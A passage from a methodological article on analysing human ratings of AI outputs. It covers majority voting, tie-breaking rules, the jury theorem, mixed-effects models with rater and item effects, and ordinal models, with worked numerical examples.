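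Even there, the pools gave different labels on 23.6% of items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In the other disagreements, one pool called a tie. A second data set, MT-Bench, had votes from the benchmark's authors and from recruited experts. On its 246 comparably unanimous items, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

The 9.2% figure doesn't establish that experts and crowd workers have different preferences, although Jha attributes the reversals to which pool a researcher hires. Two pairs of people from the same population would also disagree sometimes. If 80% of people preferred one output and 20% the other on every item, two pairs that were each unanimous would choose opposite outputs 11% of the time. The figure is therefore good evidence that a unanimous label from two people can be unreliable, but weaker evidence that experts and crowd workers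 prefer different outputs.

On both data sets, the six systems ranked in the same order whichever pool supplied the labels. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average over thousands of items, and most of the systems were far enough apart that the remaining shifts didn't change their order.

Jha then estimated how much of this stability was luck. On MultiPref, the shifts in systems' win rates from switching pools had a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between two systems' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbours in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, and the pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the items, at least one system changed place in 28% of the resamples.

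With more systems in the same range of win rates, neighbours are closer together. Jha estimates that switching pools would change at least one place in the ranking with probability 0.86 for ten systems and 0.9997 for twenty. The calculation assumes evenly spaced systems and independent, roughly normal shifts, whose size Jha estimated from only six systems. These probabilities also count any change in the ranking, however small. With twenty systems 1.1 points apart, some neighbours will almost certainly swap, but the best system may well stay near the top.

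The cancelling doesn't help people who use the labels one at a time, such as anyone checking an automatic judge against human labels. Jha found that three AI judges agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Taking a vote can itself raise the judge's score. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that AI systems generally agree more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders. To find out whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, researchers should therefore compare it with individual raters.

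### Tie-breaking rules

Each of Jha's pools had two raters, so including all 10,461 items required a rule for when the two disagreed. A and B are the two outputs in a comparison, regardless of which system wrote each. Under the rule "A, then tie, then B", the pool's label is whichever of its two raters' labels comes first in that list.

| Rule for splits within a pool | Opposite winners | Systems that change place |
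|---|---|---|
| Call every split a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

The share of opposite winners varies twelvefold between rules, even though the ratings are the same. Under one rule, four of the six systems change rank. Jha attributes this to a skew in the data, where labels favouring B outnumber those favouring A by 1.78 to 1. A rule that favours one position helps any system that appears there more often, so researchers should balance positions across systems before using such a rule.

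Even a tie-breaking rule that looks neutral can change the result. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a protocol that combines labels from several AI systems and breaks ties alphabetically. Suppose four human raters judge outputs, each of which half of all people would find harmful. The raters will tie on 37.5% of the outputs. If the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", breaking ties alphabetically makes every tie "safe", and the measured harm rate is 31%. If the labels are "harmful" and "harmless", every tie becomes "harmful", and the rate is 69%.

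Breaking ties with a coin toss, or counting a tie as half for each label, avoids this bias but wastes a rater. A four-person vote with coin-toss ties gives exactly the same long-run rates as a three-person vote, and a six-person vote gives the same rates as a five-person vote.

Ties may also explain a reported reversal in how two systems ranked. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers to 107 prompts on local topics. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three systems' answers as acceptable or not. When the researchers picked the most accepted answer to each prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash won 57 prompts, GPT-5-Nano 36 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview 14. But GPT-5-Nano had the most acceptances overall, with 220 out of 321, against 212 for DeepSeek and 193 for Gemini.

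The two counts disagree here, but the disagreement may depend on how ties were broken. On 44 of the 107 prompts, there was a tie for the most accepted answer, and Chua and colleagues don't state how they chose a winner. Those ties could account for DeepSeek's entire lead of 21 prompts. DeepSeek's answers were also listed first, and a common software default is to return the first of several equal options.

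GPT-5-Nano's lead in acceptances is small too. It amounts to 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.7 points if all the judgements were independent. And when each answer gets its own majority vote, GPT-5-Nano passes on 80 prompts and DeepSeek on 79. The reversal therefore comes from allowing one winner per prompt when participants often accepted several answers. (The researchers also instructed the systems to take different stances, so the study wasn't a test of which system is better.)

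Rankings changed more in EXIST 2023, a competition described by Bazaid and Zubiaga in which teams detected sexist tweets. Six people had labelled each tweet. The team that came first when scored against the majority labels came 14th to 16th when scored against the full distribution of labels. Majority voting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since teams also gained points in the second ranking for predicting how the raters would divide.

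### Whose labels disappear

Majority voting loses little when it discards careless mistakes, but in many data sets the outvoted raters seem to have read the item properly and drawn the line between labels in a different place. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive.

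HateXplain's raters also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or offensive, 58.2% had more than half of their highlighted words in common, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap is better explained by different thresholds than by inattention. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to rule out noise.

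The Arabic comments support the same conclusion. Bazaid and Zubiaga mixed in 450 comments with clear answers as a check, and every rater got at least 95.3% of them right. Yet of the three Moroccan raters, one called 33.2% of comments sexist, another 55.3%, and the third about 51.5%, a figure calculated from the published averages.

If raters differ only in where they draw the line, the majority label is always the middle rater's label. The strictest and most lenient raters then have no effect on the result, however far they are from the middle. The Moroccan voted rate of 49.2%, for example, is close to the middle rater's 51.5%. Ignoring their thresholds protects the result from one eccentric or careless rater, but it also means that a three-person panel's result can reflect just one person's threshold.

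When a system is evaluated against voted labels, agreeing with an outvoted rater counts as an error. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on the voted HateXplain labels, and it matched those labels on 80% of unanimous posts but only 58% of the others. The 58% is less poor than it sounds, because one of the three raters disagrees with every 2–1 label, so the raters themselves match such labels only 67% of the time.

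### When voting is the right analysis

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has one correct and one incorrect answer, and each rater independently picks the correct one with the same probability $c$, which is above one half, then a majority is more reliable than one rater, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the panel grows. The threshold formula, with $c$ in place of $p$, gives the size of the gain. If each rater is right 80% of the time, the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three raters and 94.2% with five.

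Here the researcher wants shares pushed towards 0 or 1, because the dissenting votes are mistakes. Low agreement gives reason to doubt each of the conditions.

Some rating questions have a correct answer, such as whether a summary gets a date right, but others may not, such as whether a joke is offensive. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, restrict their analysis of voting to questions with a ground truth for this reason. Low agreement doesn't show which kind of question it is, since people also disagree about hard factual questions. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that majority voting on safety labels lumps together raters' mistakes, unclear rules and differing values. Adding raters corrects only the mistakes, and on a question of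 values the vote only shows which view is more common among the raters.

**Raters are better than chance.** If raters are right only 60% of the time, a three-person majority is right 64.8% of the time, and it takes about 65 raters to reach 95%. A 2–1 label is only as likely to be right as a single rater's label, however accurate the raters are, because two of the votes cancel and leave one. The gain from a three-person vote comes entirely from the unanimous items, and you can't tell which items those are if the data set keeps only the majority label.

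Majority voting also needs raters to be better than chance on each item, which a good average doesn't guarantee. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 14 voters who are each right 70% of the time on every question reach a correct majority 93.8% of the time. If their accuracy is instead 51% on half of the questions and 89% on the rest, the average is still 70%, but the majority is right only about 76% of the time. If the two accuracies are 45% and 95%, a very large panel would be right on half of the questions, while one person would be right on 70%.

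Agreement rates can't show whether raters are usually right or usually wrong, because raters who are right 30% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 70% of the time. Including items with known answers can help, but these are usually the easy ones.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the condition that raters err independently "notoriously violated". In their review *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that it is also in tension with the requirement that raters be competent. Raters may judge a misleading item independently, but most of them get it wrong. They may still be competent on average across all items, but then their errors are not independent, because they cluster on the misleading ones.

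Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the clustering on language-inference questions with 100 human labels each. If $\phi$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, $k$ votes are equivalent to about $k/[1 + (k-1)\phi]$ independent votes. Ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the data set. At the same correlations, three raters would be equivalent to 2.3 to 2.6.

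Kohli estimated the human figures by drawing labels at random from the 100 collected for each item, so the figures reflect only the dependence between raters that comes from sharing difficult items. Raters on a real panel who trained together could make errors that are more dependent. Kohli also counted a label as an error if it differed from the majority of those 100 people, which is a debatable standard on contested items.

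Nine AI judges did much worse, providing only 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes. On one data set, their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Adding AI judges to a small human panel may therefore add few independent votes.

Voting can still be useful when these conditions fail. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove that, under weaker assumptions, large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Voting is also simple and needs no estimates of each rater's accuracy, unlike methods such as *STABLEVAL* (2026).

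Another argument for voting comes from training classifiers. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, show that using every label is more efficient when the statistical model of the raters is right, but majority-vote labels are more robust when it is wrong. This robustness matters less when comparing two systems' harm rates, because a plain average of the ratings doesn't need a model of the raters.

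The case for majority voting is strongest when the decision in use is itself a vote. If a platform removes a post whenever two of three moderators call it harmful, $V_3(p)$ is the probability of removal, and low agreement among raters is no reason not to estimate it. The evaluation should use the platform's panel size and tie-breaking rule, and raters similar to its moderators. In the earlier example, a five-rater evaluation would pick the wrong system for a platform that uses panels of three.

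Extra ratings are still useful in that case. With five raters per output, the researcher can average the majority verdicts of all ten possible trios. An output that two of the five raters call harmful counts as 0.3, because three of the ten trios would remove it, and an output that three call harmful counts as 0.7.

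## Mixed-effects models with raters and items

Unlike the per-item t-test, a linear mixed-effects model estimates how much raters' preferences between the systems vary and includes that variation in the standard error. It works on the individual scores, so the researcher doesn't have to average them or take a majority vote first.

### The model term by term

Let $y_{ijs}$ be the score that rater $j$ gives to system $s$ on item $i$, and let $x_s$ be +½ for system A and −½ for system B. The model is

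$$y_{ijs} = \mu + u_j + v_i + (\delta + b_j + a_i)\,x_s + \varepsilon_{ijs}$$

Many researchers fit it with lme4, a package for the statistical language R, where the same model is

`rating ~ system + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item)`

In each pair of brackets, the word after the bar names the group whose members differ, and the terms before the bar list how they differ. The 1 lets the overall level vary from member to member, which is called a random intercept. The term "system" lets the difference between the two systems vary in the same way, which is called a random slope.

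| Part of the R formula | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| system, outside the brackets | $\delta$ | Average difference between A and B (the fixed effect) |
| 1, for raters | $u_j$ | Rater severity |
| system, for raters | $b_j$ | Rater-by-system effect |
| 1, for items | $v_i$ | How well both systems do on the item |
| system, for items | $a_i$ | Item-by-system effect |
| (not written) | $\varepsilon_{ijs}$ | Leftover noise in one score |

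R adds the overall mean $\mu$ automatically. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels $\mu$, $u_j$ and $v_i$, which leaves $\delta + a_i + b_j$ plus the difference between two noise terms. This is the earlier equation for $d_{ij}$. The t-test leaves out the variance of the rater slopes.

The model assumes that the random effects are drawn from normal distributions centred on zero, and it estimates the variance of each distribution. It also estimates a correlation between intercept and slope, since harsh raters, for instance, might score the systems further apart than lenient raters do.

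A rater may like both answers to a particular prompt more than other raters do, and the formula above leaves this effect in the noise. Adding `(1 | rater:item)` separates it out. If every rater scores both systems on each item they judge, the researcher can instead subtract one system's score from the other's and fit `difference ~ 1 + (1 | rater) + (1 | item)`. This gives nearly the same test with far fewer quantities to estimate.

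### How the variances are estimated

The standard method is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). It finds the variances that make the data most probable, allowing for error in the estimated average difference. In a complete crossed table this usually requires only simple arithmetic, which we can do for the invented table of three raters and four items.

1. Take each rater's and each item's average out of the 12 differences. The squares of what remains add up to 1.5, with six degrees of freedom, so the leftover variance is $\hat\sigma^2_e = 1.5/6 = 0.25$.
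2. The raters' average differences were 1.5, 0.75 and 0, which have a variance of 0.5625. Leftover noise averaged over four items would produce a variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625 even if the raters all had the same preference. Subtracting it gives $\hat\sigma^2_b = 0.5$.
3. The items' average differences were 1, 1, 1 and 0, which have a variance of 0.25. Noise averaged over three raters accounts for 0.083, leaving $\hat\sigma^2_a = 0.167$.

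Step 2 divides the sum of squared deviations by two, one less than the number of raters, to get the variance. Ordinary maximum likelihood would in effect divide by three, which makes the variance a third too small. This bias matters with three raters, though it would hardly matter with 100.

Putting the estimates into the formula for the variance of the mean gives 0.167/4 + 0.5/3 + 0.25/12 = 0.229, so the standard error is 0.48. The average difference of 0.75 is then 1.57 standard errors from zero, and p ≈ 0.22. The pooled t-test gave p = 0.012 on the same ratings.

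The fitted model also estimates each rater's preference and each item's effect, and it pulls these estimates towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Rater 1's average difference is 0.75 above the overall mean. The model attributes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.0625) = 89% of this to rater 1's preference and the rest to noise, so it estimates $b_1$ as 0.67. Item 4 is 0.75 below the mean, but its average comes from only three ratings and items vary less than raters, so the model keeps only 67% of the gap and estimates $a_4$ as −0.50. Shrinkage helps researchers find unusual raters or items, because the most extreme raw averages tend to come from those with the least data.

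### The worked example continued

In the larger example, three raters score two systems on 100 prompts, with $\sigma^2_a = 0.5$, $\sigma^2_b = 0.04$ and $\sigma^2_e = 1.5$. Suppose A scores 0.3 points higher on average and the estimated variances match the true ones. The false positive rates in the last column are for two equal systems.

| Analysis | Standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | p | False positives |
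|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled t-test | 0.082 | 3.7 | 299 | 0.0003 | 29% |
| Mixed model, random intercepts only | 0.078 | 3.9 | 497 | 0.0001 | 32% |
| Per-item t-test | 0.100 | 3.0 | 99 | 0.003 | 20% |
| Mixed model, intercepts and slopes | 0.153 | 1.96 | 3.2 | 0.14 | about 6% |

All four analyses give the same estimate of the difference, but only the last one's 95% confidence interval includes zero. That interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.77, compared with 0.14 to 0.46 for the pooled t-test.

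The 3.2 degrees of freedom matter as much as the larger standard error. They measure how well the data pin down the standard error itself. Most of the uncertainty comes from the raters' preferences, and three raters supply only two degrees of freedom for estimating how much those preferences vary. Satterthwaite's approximation combines the sources:

$$\frac{(5.5 + 3.0 - 1.5)^2}{5.5^2/2 + 3.0^2/99 + 1.5^2/198} \approx 3.2$$

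Here 5.5 is 100 times the variance of a rater's average difference, 3.0 is three times the variance of an item's average difference, and 1.5 is the leftover variance. In the denominator, each is divided by its own degrees of freedom, and the raters' term is much larger than the other two.

With 3.2 degrees of freedom, a result must be about 3.1 standard errors from zero to be significant. The threshold of 1.96 is for large samples, and someone who applied it here would just about declare A the winner. The mistake is easy to make because lme4 prints t without a p-value. The lmerTest package adds one, using Satterthwaite's method or the similar Kenward–Roger method. In their simulations of rating studies, Card and colleagues counted any t above 1.96 as a detection, even with three raters, so their already low estimates of power for such studies are probably too high.

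### Random intercepts alone

The second row of the table is a mixed model without the slopes, `rating ~ system + (1 | rater) + (1 | item)`. It does slightly worse than the pooled t-test. The intercepts remove only rater severity and item difficulty, so the model treats the raters' preferences as independent noise across the 300 ratings of each system.

Researchers often fit random intercepts without random slopes. In their conference tutorial *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, Kuhn and Couch (2025) fit a random intercept for each question, which they call a minimalist approach, and mention that raters could have random terms too. In their example, three AI systems answer 25 programming questions three times each. Without a random slope that lets the differences between systems vary by question, the three runs count as separate evidence about which system is better in general.

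*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a diabetes study with crossed raters. The researchers built 12 patient cases around glucose-monitor readings, with 12 patient questions each. An AI system based on GPT-5.1 answered all 144 questions, and six senior UK clinicians each answered the questions for two cases. Each of the 288 answers then received scores from three of the six clinicians, who rated it from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as accuracy and empathy. The raters were not told who wrote an answer and never scored their own. The AI system averaged 4.37 and the clinicians 3.58.

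Guo and colleagues' main analysis included random intercepts for case and rater but no random slopes. The estimated difference was 0.782 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.692 to 0.872. If the residual standard deviation were about 0.67, 864 independent ratings would give an interval that narrow. But the ratings came from six people, who may have liked the AI system's style to different degrees.

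The direction of the result would probably be the same under a better model. The lead would lose significance only if the standard deviation of the raters' preferences exceeded roughly 0.7 points, a little more than the largest value in Card and colleagues' data sets. But a standard deviation of 0.3 would make the interval more than three times as wide as the published one, running from about 0.5 to 1.1.

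Even with rater slopes, the study would leave two gaps. The six people who wrote the human answers differed widely, averaging from 40 to 191 words per answer, so a claim about clinicians in general also needs a random effect for the author. The raters could also usually tell the sources apart, and were right 87.5% of the time when they guessed. If clinicians as a group favour or resent answers they take to be an AI system's, that bias shifts every rater's scores in the same direction, and no random effect can detect it.

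Researchers can also mistake the effect of missing slopes for greater statistical power. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed peer reviews written by people and by AI systems. The researchers compared the factual correctness of points made by GPT-5.2 and by the top-rated human reviewer. A paired test on averages for each paper gave p = 0.046, while a mixed model of the individual points, with one random intercept per paper, gave p < 0.001. The researchers suggest that the mixed model has more power because it uses the points directly. That may explain part of the difference, but the model also has no random slope to account for papers on which GPT-5.2 does unusually well or badly, and leaving out that slope also makes p-values smaller.

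### Unequal numbers of ratings

In a balanced design, the estimated difference is the same whichever random effects the model includes. Matuschek and colleagues point out that an ordinary average would give the same estimate, and that the random effects change only the standard error. In unbalanced data, the choice of random effects also changes the estimate.

Suppose three raters each judge their own set of prompts, and the variances are those of the worked example. Rater 1 compares the systems on 180 prompts and prefers A by 0.6 points on average. Raters 2 and 3 judge 60 prompts each and prefer A by 0.1 and by nothing. The plain average of all 300 differences is 0.38, because rater 1 supplies 60% of them. The mixed model weights each rater by

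$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2_b + (\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_e)/n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of prompts that rater $j$ judged. Rater 1's weight is then 42%, and the estimate is 0.28. If all raters had the same preferences, the weights would follow the number of prompts. If preferences varied a great deal, the weights would be nearly equal, since the 180th judgement from one person adds little to what we know about people in general.

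This often matters with crowd workers, because a few of them may supply most of the ratings. If the fastest workers are also the least careful, or favour longer answers, the plain average mostly reflects their ratings.

A second kind of imbalance arises when raters don't score both systems on the same items. Suppose a lenient rater, who averages 4, scores 80 of A's answers and 20 of B's, while a harsh rater, who averages 2, scores 20 of A's and 80 of B's. Even if the systems are equally good, A would average 3.6 and B 2.4. The random intercept for raters estimates each rater's severity and removes nearly all of this false 1.2-point gap. A paired t-test would have to discard every score that had no matching score for the other system.

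A slope's variance can't be told apart from random error when there is only one observation per unit in each condition (Barr, 2013, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*). If each item gets one rater, for example, an item-by-system effect looks identical to a momentary lapse by that rater. The researcher should then leave out the item slope. This does no harm, because the variation becomes part of the random error, which is independent across items and so enters the standard error correctly. The rater slope has to stay as long as each rater judges several items.

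### Three raters and a variance of zero

Adding the rater slope to the formula doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its variance. With three raters, even if we knew each one's preference exactly, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of preferences in the population would run from about half to six times the estimate.

Noise makes this worse. In the worked example, the true $\sigma^2_b$ is 0.04, but the estimate would fall between 0.001 and 0.06 in half of all studies with this design, and above 0.18 in one in 40. In about 24% of studies, the three raters' averages would lie closer together than noise alone would typically put them, and the subtraction in step 2 would give a negative number. A variance can't be negative, so the software reports zero, and lme4 also reports a "boundary (singular) fit".

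The estimate $\hat\sigma^2_b$ can be zero even when the raters' preferences differ. The mixed model's test then becomes the per-item t-test, with a standard error of 0.100 and about 99 degrees of freedom. Under the model's normality assumption, how closely the three raters agree is independent of how far their average is from the population's. So in the 24% of studies with a zero estimate, equal systems would produce a false positive about 20% of the time, just as with the per-item test. These studies account for roughly three quarters of the mixed model's overall false-positive rate of 6%.

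If the estimate of $\sigma_b$ is zero, a researcher can recompute the test with values that other studies make plausible. In the worked example, a difference of 0.3 has t = 3.0 if $\sigma_b$ is 0, 2.6 if it is 0.1, 1.96 if it is 0.2 and 1.2 if it is 0.4. The conclusion therefore depends on whether raters' preferences vary by more than about 0.2 points. Three raters are too few to determine this, and the researcher can say so in the write-up. A Bayesian version of the model does something similar in one step. The researcher specifies in advance how plausible different values of $\sigma_b$ are (the prior), and the model averages over those values, also weighting them by how well they fit the data. With three raters the prior will have a large influence, so the researcher should report it and try others.

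*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that collecting more judgements from the same people doesn't solve the problem. It reanalyses a data set in which four people decided, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four people judged which of the pooled labels and explanations were valid.

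Chew and colleagues fitted mixed models to find the sources of the disagreement. The outcomes were yes-or-no, so the standard deviations are on the log-odds scale, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Outcome | Items | Labellers | Judges | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | – | 0.22 between labelling rounds |
| Labeller later rejects their own label | 0.05 | 1.19 | – | – |
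| Judge accepts a label as valid | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.48 for particular pairs of labeller and judge |

Whether items or people varied more depended on the question. On some sentence pairs, many labellers disagreed with the consensus, but how often labellers later rejected their own work depended almost entirely on the individual labeller.

The last model, fitted to 7,710 judgements, estimated that a typical judge would accept a typical label about 90% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 97%. The interval is wide despite the many judgements because there were only four judges. Dividing the judges' standard deviation of 1.08 by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 0.54, which is nearly all of the estimate's standard error of 0.56. The interval is probably still too narrow, because it treats the 1.08 as well estimated. Chew and colleagues warn that with few annotators, or little overlap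 between them, the model can fail to separate the sources of variation or estimate some of them at the boundary of their possible values.

The 0.48 for particular pairs also needs careful interpretation, because the 16 pairs include each person judging their own labels, and people may be kinder to their own work.

### How many random effects to include

When a model has too many terms for the data, the software may fail to converge on estimates, or it may return an implausible one, such as a correlation of exactly 1. The full model for two systems has seven variances and correlations. Three of these describe raters, and three raters are hardly enough to estimate them. The researcher then has to simplify the model, and psychologists have argued for over a decade about how to do it.

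Barr and colleagues argued for the "maximal" structure, which includes every random intercept and slope the design allows. The researcher chooses this structure from the design before seeing the data, and simplifies it only if the model fails to converge. This protects against false positives from an omitted slope and removes the temptation to try several models and keep the one with the lowest p-value.

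The opposing view is that the data should determine which random effects to include. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, replied that a maximal model is often more complex than the data can support, and that failure to converge is a symptom of this. Matuschek and colleagues agree that no variance is likely to be exactly zero, but object that estimating a small one badly reduces statistical power.

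They measured the cost with simulated experiments in which 50 participants responded to 20 items under two conditions. The true effect was 25 milliseconds, with leftover noise of 300. In the first set of simulations neither participants nor items had any preferences, so the slopes were superfluous:

| Random effects in the model | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts, slopes and correlations | 3.0% | 36.4% |
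| Intercepts and slopes | 3.3% | 37.7% |
| Intercepts only | 5.1% | 45.5% |

The maximal model was too conservative and lost nine percentage points of power. In a second set of simulations, the standard deviation of the slopes ranged from 0 to 120 milliseconds. Matuschek and colleagues started from the maximal model and used likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well two models fit, to decide which terms to remove. They kept removing terms as long as the p-value stayed above a lenient threshold of 0.2. When the standard deviation of the slopes was small, up to about 40 milliseconds, the selected model had clearly more power than the maximal one. Its false positive rate rose above 5%, but not much above the maximal model's highest rate.

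*Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* later simulated designs where each condition has its own items, and found that superfluous terms reduced power less severely. The dispute continues, and *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, still describes a maximal and a data-driven school.

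Whether Matuschek and colleagues' approach suits ratings of AI systems depends largely on the number of raters. The approach works when a slope too small to detect is also too small to raise the false positive rate much. This was true of the participants in their simulations, where a participant slope of 40 milliseconds adds 40²/50 = 32 to the squared standard error, against 180 from residual noise. It isn't true in the worked example with three raters, where the rater slope supplies 57% of the squared standard error, yet the likelihood-ratio test at p = 0.2 would remove it in about 54% of studies. The analysis would fall back to the per-item test in those studies, and the overall false positive rate would rise from about 6% to 11%. It would be higher still at the more common threshold of 0.05.

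A researcher with few raters should keep the rater slope even if the data suggest dropping it, and simplify other parts of the model. The correlations between random effects can be dropped first, as in Card and colleagues' models, which omitted them partly to help with convergence. Analysing rating differences also removes the rater and item intercepts. With several dozen raters the choice matters less, and letting the data decide is defensible if the researcher fixes the selection rule beforehand.

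None of this recovers the power lost by having only three raters. Matuschek and colleagues note that the choice of method matters less in experiments with more participants and items, and it also matters less with more raters.

### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now promotes mixed models for evaluating AI systems. Its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions of that kind that the test might have included. Choosing between these quantities means choosing whether to treat items as fixed or random. Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state which quantity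 they are estimating and what they assume.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different standard errors. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary, explains that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from the choice of questions. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, and running each system several times per question can narrow the interval. A mixed model can narrow it further but requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. NIST presents the mixed model as one promising method and doesn't require it.

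Keller and colleagues tested the methods on 22 AI systems and three benchmarks. Their model separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of systems averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On the set about small tables of data, the systems were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the set about logical fallacies, their scores varied less between questions, but they were less consistent on each one.

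These data are answers to benchmark questions, with no human ratings, so the model has no terms for raters. Repeated runs of a system on a question are independent, so their noise averages out as runs accumulate. Collecting more judgements from the same three people doesn't average out those people's shared effect on the ratings, because their preferences carry over from one judgement to the next. NIST's mixed models therefore tend to give narrower intervals than the simple formula, while a mixed model of human ratings usually gives a wider interval than the per-item t-test. A researcher who adapts the NIST approach to human ratings has to add rater intercepts and slopes, and should expect to lose the gain in precision.

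## Models for ordered scores, yes-or-no labels and preferences

The linear mixed model treats the steps between scores as equal, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 5. But a 1–5 scale only puts answers in order, and it may take a much larger improvement in an output to move a rater from 2 to 3 than from 4 to 5. Yes-or-no labels and choices between two outputs fit the linear model even less well, because they take only two values. Each of these formats has its own mixed model, which keeps the rater and item effects but changes how they produce a rating. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for evaluating systems built from several AI components, chooses the statistical model according to the type of scale.

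### Thresholds on a hidden scale

For ordered scores, the usual choice is the cumulative link mixed model. It assumes that a rater's impression of quality lies on a continuous, unobserved scale (statisticians call it latent), and that four thresholds cut this scale into the five scores. The probability of a score of $k$ or lower is

$$P(y_{ijs} \le k) = \mathrm{logit}^{-1}(\theta_k - \eta_{ijs}), \qquad \eta_{ijs} = u_j + v_i + (\delta + b_j + a_i)\,x_s$$

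where $\mathrm{logit}^{-1}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The sum $\eta$ contains the same effects as the linear model. The thresholds $\theta_1 < \theta_2 < \theta_3 < \theta_4$ replace the overall mean, and the logistic curve supplies the noise. (The ordered probit model uses the normal curve instead and usually gives similar results.) In R, the `clmm` function in the `ordinal` package fits the model with the same formula as lme4.

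The software estimates the thresholds from the data, so the gaps between them can differ. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found gaps from 0.62 to 1.82 in a simulated example with a 10-point scale. One extra point therefore represented almost three times as much improvement in some parts of the scale as in others.

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1, 1 and 2. For an average rater and item, $\eta$ is 0 for system B and 0.5 for system A. For a second, more severe rater, both values are lower by 1.

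| Score | B, average rater | A, average rater | B, severe rater | A, severe rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 7.6% | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 10.7% | 23.1% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 38.1% | 44.0% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 19.5% | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 18.2% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Mean score | 3.00 | 3.30 | 2.40 | 2.70 |

A's advantage raises the chance of a top score by 6.3 percentage points with the average rater and 2.8 with the severe one. In both cases it multiplies the odds of a top score by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. The model assumes that it multiplies the odds of scoring above 1, above 2 or above 3 by the same factor, which is called the proportional odds assumption. This assumption would fail if, for instance, A received both more 5s and more 1s than B.

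The mean score rises by 0.30 with either rater, so a linear model would describe these two people well. It would fit less well for a rater who is three units more severe than average. That rater's mean rises by only 0.19, from 1.41 to 1.60, because most of their scores are already at the bottom of the scale. In a linear model, the smaller gain would look like a weaker preference for A, although this rater prefers A as much as anyone on the latent scale. Some of the rater-by-system variance in a linear analysis can therefore come from scores bunching at the ends of the scale.

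### Whether the choice of model matters

Researchers have argued for decades about whether it is acceptable to average ordinal scores. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles mentioning "Likert" in three psychology journals and found that every one that analysed ordinal data had used a linear ("metric") model. They showed that this practice can produce false positives, miss real effects and reverse the order of two averages. In one comparison of ratings for two films, the linear and ordinal models led to clear but opposite conclusions about which film was rated higher, and the ordinal model fitted the ratings much better.

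Mean scores can reverse the order of two systems when impressions of one are more spread out. With the thresholds above, suppose impressions of A centre on 1.8 and impressions of B on 1.5, but A's vary twice as much. A's mean score is then 3.75 and B's is 3.89, because A's best answers can't score above 5, while its worst can fall to 1. The standard cumulative link model wouldn't recover A's lead either, because it assumes equal spread. It would put the systems about level unless the researcher let the spread differ between them.

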